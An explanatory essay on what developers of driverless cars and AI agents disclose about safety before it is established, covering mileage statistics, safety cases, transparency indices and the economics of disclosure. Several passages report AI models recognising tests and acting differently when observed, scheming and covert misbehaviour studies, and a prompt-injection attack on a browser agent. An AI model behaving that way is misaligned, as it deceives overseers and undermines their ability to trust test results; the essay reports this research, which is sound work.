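# What developers of autonomous systems tell the public about safety when they deploy

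## What does it mean to deploy a system before its safety is established?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and AI agents, which are programs that take an instruction such as "pay these invoices" and work through the steps on their own. Companies deploy such systems before anyone can show that they are acceptably safe, and what they tell the public varies. A company can say nothing about the missing evidence, describe openly what is missing, or commit to stop using the system if it fails a stated condition.

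Deployment means putting a system to real use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts both releasing a system to users and applying it to real-world tasks as deployment, so a company can deploy a model that it never sells. Deployment is external when customers use the system and internal when the company that built it does, for instance when an AI developer has an unreleased model write its code. Outsiders see far less of internal deployment, though the danger there may be greater. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones with aims their developer did not intend) as less likely in external use than in internal use.

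### Three safety statuses

A system's safety status is what the available evidence shows about its risk. The evidence may show that the risk is acceptable or unacceptable, or it may not settle the matter, in which case the status is "not established". This status does not mean that the system is dangerous. The system may well be safer than whatever it replaces, but nobody has enough evidence to tell.

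Google's early self-driving cars had a fairly encouraging record on property damage, but their safety had not been established for injuries and deaths, the outcomes people care about most. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, describes a fleet that drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Other researchers compared this record with that of human drivers and found signs that the cars had fewer crashes causing only property damage. They could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths because the cars had not driven far enough.

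Whether a system's safety counts as established also depends on the standard applied. In RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016), Kalra wrote that it was still an open question what test the cars should have to take and what would count as passing. Some people want machines that make no fatal mistakes, while others would accept machines that drive more safely than the average person. Two people can therefore agree on all the safety figures and still disagree about whether a system's risk is acceptable.

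*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) observes that when machine-learning products reach the market quickly, people can end up trusting them until they visibly fail. It calls instead for manufacturers to demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use. This is a reasonable demand, but for some harms the necessary evidence can only come from broad use.

### Why the evidence comes late

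Serious harm from a well-built system is rare, and measuring a rare event takes a great deal of exposure. Kalra and Paddock worked out how much for cars. In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Suppose that a driverless fleet has exactly this death rate, and write F for the rate per mile. The chance that the fleet drives n miles without a death is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than F, its developer needs n to be so large that this chance has dropped to 5%:

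n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths in 275 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would cover that distance without a death only one time in twenty.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance, and that assumes no deaths. If one person dies along the way, the same method requires roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it lies below a ceiling, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to evaluate this way because they cause fewer deaths to count.

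The benchmark has barely changed since. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles without a death. Waymo, which runs the driverless taxi service with the longest published record, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Even without a single death, that distance would fall just short of the requirement. The comparison is loose, because Waymo drives mostly in cities and advises against comparing its record with a national average. More importantly, Waymo drove these miles in its ride-hailing cities, after deployment.

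Evidence on more common harms accumulates much faster. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires only about 4 million injury-free miles. In Waymo's own analysis, which uses local benchmarks, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The evidence on injuries is fairly firm, but the effect on deaths alone remains an open question because the analysis's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries.

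Safety engineers fairly object that the RAND calculation treats a car as a black box, with nothing known about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, argues that nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without first taking many precautions, and that it is more useful to ask how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Counting this earlier evidence reduces the number of miles a developer needs, by an amount that depends on how good the evidence is. According to the message, the cruder calculation is still useful for checking companies that claim great safety from very little evidence.

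Kalra argued in 2016 that even if the safety of autonomous cars can only be proven after they are deployed, waiting also has victims, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. She saw an argument even for releasing cars that are somewhat worse than the average driver, provided that early use makes them improve faster. Whether that is right depends on how fast they improve and on who bears the risk until they do, including pedestrians, who share the road with these cars without having agreed to it.

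### Tests of AI models

AI models have no measure of use comparable to the miles driven by self-driving cars. Their developers rely on tests, usually called evaluations, that give a model dangerous or tempting tasks before release. The results have become harder to interpret.

Part of the trouble is that safety tests become saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum and the tests no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is not capable of doing serious harm, and a developer supports this argument with tests that the model fails. When a new model passes them all, the developer can no longer make that argument. The passes do not show that the model will hurt anyone, but they remove the evidence that it was acceptable to deploy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes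 a developer partway through this change. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so protection there has to come from safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues from inability, a judgement it holds "with some uncertainty".

The other problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing earns 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, these scores do not show that a model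 considers the question unprompted or acts on its answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% when it did not. This is a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a simulation where refusing might be correct, and went ahead anyway. Experiments that intervene on the reasoning provide stronger evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's awareness of its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, while adding thoughts about being tested reduced it. Yet *A Model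 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which similar interventions had small effects at most.

Developers' own documents do not yet show how well test results predict behaviour in use. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to shape some real choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Just as test drives are a guide to a vehicle's performance in service only if the roads are alike, a clean result from an AI test is a guide to real use only if the model would have behaved the same way unobserved. At present nobody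 knows how far to discount such results.

### Safety cases

Engineers in older industries have a standard method for reaching a judgement from imperfect evidence, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and aviation, defence and self-driving companies use it too. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds.

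A list of test results might record that a model failed all forty questions on how to grow a pathogen. A safety case would also have to explain why those forty questions cover the steps that matter, why a better prompt would not have drawn out the answers, and how much more capable the model could become after release. It would then have to connect all of this to a limit on risk. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills a thousand or more people, and the case lapses once the model has improved beyond a set margin. Readers are to assume that the system is unsafe until they find the argument persuasive, which is the reverse of the market habit that the National Academies describe.

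In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies probably will not manage to write such arguments for very powerful systems if progress is fast. He was considering a demanding version, the high-assurance safety case, which might have to show that a company's total contribution to existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) stays below about 0.25%. He put the chance that companies would succeed at under 20% if a company builds, within four years, AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all remote work.

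One of Greenblatt's reasons is security. The case would have to show that the most capable state hackers could not steal the model, and he doubted that any company could reach that standard in four years without crippling its own productivity. His other main reason is scheming, in which a model hides its own aims and pretends to comply during training and tests. He gave about a 15% chance that all the research on scheming would turn out favourably, and even then he might still put its probability at 3%. The company would then need further evidence strong enough to cut the risk by a factor of about thirteen. Safeguards designed to hold even against a scheming model might cut it by a factor of ten, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that achieving this would be too burdensome to be feasible. Earlier AI systems could speed up the work, but most of the speed-up would come from systems that need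 safety cases themselves.

Greenblatt allows that scheming may very well turn out not to be a problem, but he argues that a company could have an 80% chance of being fine and no way to confirm that it is. This is the clearest case of safety not being established. The numbers are his personal estimates, which he says depend heavily on prior beliefs, so the exact 20% should not carry much weight. The structure of the argument is more reliable, because it requires only that gathering the evidence takes longer than building the systems.

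He also expected that a company without a safety case would continue anyway. A pause might have to last years, after which the company could no longer compete. He thought that in many circumstances a relatively responsible company should not pause, because it could use its position to reduce the risk from others. Many people would reject that judgment, but anyone who accepts his prediction that companies will continue should care a good deal about what they say while they do.

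Safety engineers have since raised a different objection. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend that much of what AI researchers call a safety case departs from the safety-engineering method whose reputation it relies on. In safety engineering, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. In AI, the case is mostly an argument, made at release, that testers could not find anything wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly, they write, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A case assembled at the end risks becoming what the profession calls paper safety, a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

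Their remedy is to log hazards from the start, reduce each one, and record who accepts the risk that remains. This would improve the documents, but it is less clear that it answers Greenblatt. One of their examples of risk reduction is OpenAI and Apollo's success in cutting a model's scheming from over 10% to under 1%, with the remainder treated as risk that the developer may accept. But in the same line of work, covert behaviour rose again when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of its situation. Careful records cannot make up for a measurement that nobody fully trusts, so calling a document a safety case does not change a system's status unless the argument in it is sound.

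### Silence, candid disclosure and binding self-commitment

A company might be about to launch an agent that reads and pays invoices for small firms. In 2,000 simulated tasks, the agent has never made an unauthorised payment. By the formula from the driving example, three divided by 2,000 is 0.15%, so the tests are consistent with an error rate of up to about one task in 670. If customers run 100,000 tasks a day, that is up to 150 unauthorised payments daily, assuming the agent behaves with real money as it did in the simulation. The true number may be zero, but the tests have not established that the agent is safe.

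A developer could stay silent by deploying a system without saying whether its safety has been established. The launch page would cover the price, the features and perhaps some impressive accuracy scores. Everything on it could be true, and a developer can publish a great deal and still be silent in this sense.

The company could choose candid disclosure, which means publicly stating what it knows, what it does not know and why it is deploying anyway. It would publish the 2,000 tasks along with the 0.15%, admit that simulated invoices are tidier than real ones, and explain why it is going ahead, for example because a cap on each payment keeps any single loss small. Customers could then decide whether that reason is good enough.

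Or it could make a binding self-commitment, which is a promise to meet a safety condition or stop, backed by a penalty for breaking it. The company might sign contracts that require it to switch off payments if an outside auditor finds more than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks, and to pay every customer a fixed sum for each day it delays. A blog post announcing that the company "would not hesitate" to switch the agent off would not be binding, because the company would owe nothing if it broke its word. A company can combine a commitment with disclosure, and a commitment is hard to judge without some disclosure.

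All of these differ from unsupported reassurance, such as the company writing that its agent is safe and that customers can trust it with their money. The company would then be claiming the status "acceptable" when its evidence supports only "not established". A company that stays silent makes no such claim, one that is candid claims only what its evidence supports, and one that makes a binding commitment has something to lose if it breaks it. A true statement can also give unsupported reassurance. "Zero unauthorised payments in testing" is accurate, but most readers will take it to mean far more than 2,000 simulated tasks can show.

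AI developers make such statements mainly in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. A risk report appears periodically and gives the developer's overall judgement of the risk from all its deployed models. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, so it is the usual place to look for a commitment.

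## What do developers of AI agents publish about safety, and what do they leave out?

Developers of AI agents publish far more about what their products can do than about their safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the makers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. Each agent had to act with little supervision, be open to the public and handle general tasks. It also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The sample has 12 chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, 5 browser agents, which click through websites on a user's behalf, and 13 business platforms, on which companies set up their own agents.

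The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in total, from websites, technical documentation, papers and product demos. They did not test how the agents behave. Every company had four weeks to correct its entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

Researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Eight fields per agent concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of these 240 fields (56%) were empty. The share of empty fields was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and the agent from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, each had information in one.

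| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

The most common safety disclosures contain the least information about risk. With a bug bounty, for example, people learn where to report a flaw, but not how many flaws the developer already knows about. The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This list involves some judgement, because a case study in the same paper credits only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini agent with one.

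Business platforms tend to publish compliance certificates instead. A typical one is SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. Only five of the 30 agents had no compliance standard on record. These certificates are worth having, but an agent that keeps every invoice confidential can still pay the wrong ones, so customers may easily take more reassurance from the certificates than is justified.

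### Nobody reports on the whole product

Part of the gap comes from the way companies build agents. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run agents on their own models. Most others take a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families and add the tools, memory and permissions that turn it into an agent. The model's maker publishes a system card but cannot test every product that other companies build on the model. The company building the agent knows its own product but has limited insight into the model. Since an agent's behaviour depends on both, Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

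Three parties share responsibility for HubSpot's Breeze agents. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot runs the platform, and a business customer fills in a template describing what the agent should do. By default, HubSpot requires a person to approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically, for example when a database record changes, can work in the background without approval. HubSpot says that a security firm tested its defences but does not disclose the method or the results. The customer knows what the agent is for but cannot inspect the underlying model, and is unlikely to write a system card.

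Perplexity's Comet is a browser that carries out tasks with little chance for the user to step in midway. The researchers found no safety evaluation of the agent and no third-party testing. In 2025, outside security researchers showed that a malicious web page could include instructions that Comet would follow as commands, an attack called prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but no safety results for Comet itself.

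OpenAI is better placed to report on the safety of ChatGPT Agent than developers that use another company's model, because it controls both the model and the software around it. Its system card for the agent covers misuse, attempts to bypass the safeguards, cyber capabilities and autonomy. A developer can publish this kind of report only if it owns its model or its supplier is unusually open about the model.

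Some of the missing information matters to people who never chose to use an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. They also found no documented way to stop four agents that act autonomously. The index covers only public products, so it leaves out internal deployment.

### What companies promise to publish

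Outsiders can compare a safety framework's promises about disclosure with what the company later publishes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies that had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. They scored the frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary), and gave more credit for firm commitments ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may"). Anthropic came first with 34% overall, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. Even so, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

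Companies scored between 0% and 77% on transparency about evaluation results. A promise to share results with the relevant people counts for 85% of this score, and a promise not to interfere with what outside testers report counts for the other 15%. No company made the second promise, so Anthropic's 77% comes entirely from its mark of 90% for sharing, weighted at 85%.

Anthropic earned that mark by specifying who would receive what information. It promised summaries of its evaluations to the public and staff, and reports to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also promised to notify a government authority if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections. OpenAI and Microsoft each received 75% for sharing, which comes to 64%. OpenAI promised to publish the factors behind its release decisions, but only for "major deployments", and it did not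 promise to alert anyone if a model reached the "Critical" level of capability. Microsoft promised to publish information on its models' capabilities and limitations, and seemed to share substantial detail about safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Google DeepMind received 50% for sharing, or 43% after weighting. It said it was "aiming" to inform government authorities if a model crossed one of its capability thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety, and it did not commit to publishing its evaluation results. Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 21%, and Magic and Naver scored zero.

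These differences barely affect the overall ranking. One item covers transparency about evaluation results and another covers reporting risks and governance to outsiders, and each counts for 1.25% of the total score. A company could publish nothing and lose only 2.5 points out of 100, so the overall score is a poor guide to openness.

Some developers also publish more or less than they promise. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to tell outsiders about its risks, and it promised in its framework to share evaluation results, yet it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (a shorter document similar to a system card). Google DeepMind scored only 25% on the same item because its framework does not commit it to system cards, but Google published one of the four system cards that cover a specific agent.

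Companies that had not published a framework received no score, so they didn't lower the median. Six of them had signed the Seoul pledge, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third, and the researchers disclose this.

### Companies and countries

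The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does grade companies without frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six domains, each deciding how to weigh the indicators. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. One domain, Information Sharing, was also graded in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The table lists the Information Sharing grades from both editions beside the framework scores for transparency about evaluation results.

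| Company | Base | Promises to share test results (2025) | Information Sharing, winter 2025 | Information Sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 77% | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 64% | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | 43% | C | B− |
| Meta | US | 21% | D− | D+ |
| xAI | US | 21% | C | D |
| Z.ai | China | no framework | C− | D |
| Alibaba | China | no framework | D+ | D |
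| DeepSeek | China | no framework | C− | D− |
| Mistral | France | no framework | not graded | D− |

The widest gap is between three companies and all the others, and it does not follow national borders. The American company xAI has the same summer grade as the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral has the same grade as DeepSeek, even though Mistral is based in Europe, which has the most ambitious AI law.

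Chinese developers publish fewer of the documents these surveys look for. In the AI Agent Index, only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, and two native speakers checked that the researchers had not missed documents in Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues caution that the companies may comply with safety standards without saying so publicly. The Future of Life Institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation because Western companies work in a system that puts more weight on voluntary self-governance and public documents than China's does. Its reviewers also found differences among Chinese companies. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Alibaba was credited for openness about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

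The surveys disagree on which companies have a safety framework. The AI Agent Index counts Z.ai as the only Chinese developer that publishes one, but the SaferAI researchers and the Future of Life Institute list it among the companies that have none. The AI Agent Index accepts general statements on safety and trust, while the other two look for a policy on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

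### Is disclosure rising or falling?

The longest series covers foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for many products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the developers of these models on 100 indicators, many of which have little to do with safety, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays for data labour. Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average later rose to 58 and then fell to 40 in the latest edition, according to a second-hand summary, FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. Another second-hand summary, aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also gives 40, with IBM first and xAI and the image company Midjourney at the bottom.

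The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced new indicators, and the team also made several existing ones harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, including the two with the lowest scores. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on themselves, while the researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). A company that fills in its own report can point to documents that an outsider might overlook.

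The Information Sharing grades are more comparable between editions because the domain had ten indicators both times and most of the reviewers stayed the same. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, six received lower grades and two received higher ones. Their average fell from 2.0 to 1.7, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a D is worth 1.0. Anthropic and OpenAI each dropped by one step, which could be noise in a panel of seven people, but xAI and DeepSeek each dropped a full letter, which is harder to attribute to noise.

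Safety frameworks are the main exception. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Fuller frameworks can still contain weaker promises: xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" in the third version of its framework.

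Some information may also be moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, reports that progress in public reporting is uneven and that model providers increasingly share information privately. Governments could therefore be learning more about these systems while customers learn less. Public disclosure by most developers has probably declined since 2024, but the evidence is limited, and no survey has tracked the publication of safety test results for agents from year to year.

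Most of these numbers also predate any legal duty to disclose in the United States. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the AI Agent Index closed its records. The framework scores, the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index and the winter 2025 grades also came before the law took effect. Anthropic's framework score is based on a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Only the summer 2026 grades reflect any time under the new rules, and that was about five months. The law is aimed at companies that train frontier models, so there is little reason to expect it to make builders such as HubSpot and Perplexity publish what they leave out.

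### What the scores measure

None of these surveys checks whether what a company publishes is true. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues also take each framework at face value and score whether it contains a process, regardless of quality. A company could earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would cross it before release.

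The Information Sharing category also covers more than its name suggests. Five of its ten indicators record whether a company joined or endorsed a voluntary scheme, and one of those five concerns the institute's own questionnaire. None covers whether a company published the results of its safety tests, which the institute considers under a different heading. xAI's grade fell from C to D in the same edition in which it first failed to return the questionnaire. Because reviewers chose their own weights, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall the missing questionnaire explains.

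A company can invite criticism by being more open than its rivals. Of the nine developers, only OpenAI disclosed how its external safety testing relates to internal deployment. It reported that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute's recommendations to OpenAI now include evaluating such risks before broad internal use begins. Its rivals may well do the same or worse, but they disclosed nothing specific for the reviewers to criticize.

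An agent with a full set of safety documents is not necessarily safer. Claude Code, with information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, with information in one, are both among the eight agents for which Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns. The agents can't be ranked by danger from that list, since popular products attract more people looking for flaws. Comparing safety requires observing what the systems do. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that takes this approach. The tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, and the worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

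## Why do developers stay silent, and what can outsiders infer from silence?

A customer who looks up an AI agent and finds no safety results might assume the worst, reasoning that a developer with good results would have published them. Economists have studied this inference for more than forty years, mostly for companies that sell goods or shares. It holds under strict conditions, and AI developers meet only some of them.

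### The argument for assuming the worst

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument separately in 1981. It assumes that every firm knows how risky its product is, that publishing costs nothing and that no firm can lie. Customers know that these three conditions hold. Suppose risk is spread evenly across firms from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst on the market), and at first only firms with a risk below 0.2 publish.

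The silent firms then have an average risk of 0.6, so customers assume that each of them has that risk. A firm whose true risk is 0.3 looks twice as dangerous as it is and gains by publishing, as does every other firm below 0.6. Once those firms have published, the average among the silent rises to 0.8, and the firms below 0.8 want to publish as well. This continues until only the riskiest firm has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, describes the same process among students who choose whether to reveal their grades.

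More than half of the safety fields in the AI Agent Index were empty. According to the theory of unravelling, only developers with the worst products stay silent, because outsiders take silence as a bad sign. It is unlikely that all the developers who left fields empty had the worst products, so unravelling doesn't seem to work well enough for AI agents to make disclosure laws unnecessary.

One weak point is the assumption that firms cannot lie. Smith notes that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit may stop a firm from publishing false figures. But few AI agents have had their safety tested by a third party, so outsiders may find it hard to tell a careful developer's results from a careless developer's reassurance, and the careful developer gains less by publishing.

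### When outsiders cannot tell who has evidence

The better-known explanation is that some firms have nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

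To put numbers on this, keep the even spread of risk from 0 to 1 and let p be the chance that a firm has evidence about its own product. A firm with evidence publishes if its risk is below some threshold t and otherwise stays silent. The silent group then contains a share 1 − p of all firms, which have no evidence and an average risk of 1/2, and a share p(1 − t), which have bad evidence and an average risk of (1 + t)/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so t has to equal the average risk of the silent group:

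t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

This simplifies to pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is:

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

If there are 100 firms and p is 0.75, then t is 2/3. Of the 75 firms with evidence, 50 have a risk below 2/3 and publish. The other 25 stay silent, as do the 25 firms without evidence. Customers who reason perfectly will assign a risk of 2/3 to each of the 50 silent firms. That is correct on average, but it overstates the risk of the firms without evidence, which averages 0.5, and understates the risk of the firms hiding evidence, which averages 0.83.

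| Firms with evidence | They publish if risk is below | Share of all firms that publish | Share that hide bad evidence | Share with no evidence | Chance that a silent firm is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.56 | 20% | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |

In this example, the chance that a silent firm is hiding something equals the share of firms that publish. The exact match depends on the even spread of risk, but silence should generally be stronger evidence of hidden problems when more firms publish. A missing system card is therefore stronger evidence against a leading model developer than missing test results are against a company that builds business agents on someone else's model.

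Customers still have good reason to avoid the second company's agent, whether or not the company is hiding anything. In the model, a firm without evidence is average, but when a developer could have tested its agent and chose not to, the agent's safety has not been established.

It also matters whether outsiders know that the tests took place. In Dye's later model, from *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. By the same logic, if a developer announces that it has tested a model but publishes no results, outsiders can rule out the most innocent explanation for its silence, which is that it has no results to report.

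Unravelling can also stop early because publishing is costly, even when everyone knows that the firms have evidence. Suppose that publishing costs a firm as much as an extra 0.1 of perceived risk would. If risk is spread evenly across firms, the riskiest fifth then stay silent, because looking slightly safer is not worth the cost. Smith suggests that costs are the likelier explanation where managers clearly have the information, as they do at most large AI developers. But if the cost is the same for everyone, the silent firms are still the riskiest ones. Silence stops being a sign of higher risk only when a firm has unusually high costs, for example because its results would help attackers.

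All these models predict that firms publish only good news, but in practice many publish bad news too. Smith points out that the models assume managers care only about the short-term share price, whereas real managers may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued over what they leave out. AI developers also publish unflattering results, such as Anthropic's figures on how often its AI models seem to notice they are being tested.

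### Do people notice what is missing?

The theory also assumes that customers are suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who had to act even if the sender revealed nothing. If unravelling worked, senders would reveal almost everything, because receivers would treat silence as the worst possible news.

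Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback, so senders who expected their silence to go unquestioned were often right.

More firms hide bad evidence when customers treat silence as uninformative. Suppose, in the worked example, that customers assign every silent firm the market average risk of 0.5. With p at 0.75, firms with a risk between 0.5 and 2/3 now do better by staying silent. The number of firms hiding bad evidence rises from 25 to about 38 in every 100, and the true average risk of the silent firms is 0.65, well above the 0.5 that customers assume.

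The role of feedback is the most worrying part of the experiment for AI, because people who buy an agent seldom learn what a missing test would have found, and the most serious harms are too rare for anyone to learn much from them. But the players were not professional buyers or regulators, who have more reason to ask questions and can compare different developers' documents. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary users than about these professionals.

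Even a few trusting buyers may weaken the incentive to publish safety information. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* models a market in which a small fraction of customers always buy as if the product were very safe. These customers raise profits on safer and less safe products alike, which gives firms less reason to disclose.

### Good and bad reasons for withholding

Some reasons for withholding safety information would persuade a reasonable outsider. A detailed account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help attackers. Test reports can reveal trade secrets about how a developer trained its model. Tests may also be unfinished or cover an earlier version of the model, so their results could make the model seem safer or more dangerous than it is. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that some developers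 may lack the staff and money to collect and document the information properly, which seems plausible for a small company building agents.

The same paper, by researchers some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, lists self-interested reasons for silence. Reporting a weakness can damage a developer's reputation and business and increase its legal exposure. A developer may also not want to report first, since a rival that stays silent will look better by comparison.

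Employees often know best how long their company would delay a product for safety. If the answer is "not long", saying so makes their employer sound reckless, so they have an incentive to stay silent. Outside researchers who worry about AI can also be reluctant to talk openly about precautions that take little effort, because doing so may make it seem acceptable for a company to take only those. As a result, public debate can dwell on demanding safeguards that companies are unlikely to adopt. This kind of silence is hard to detect because no particular document is missing.

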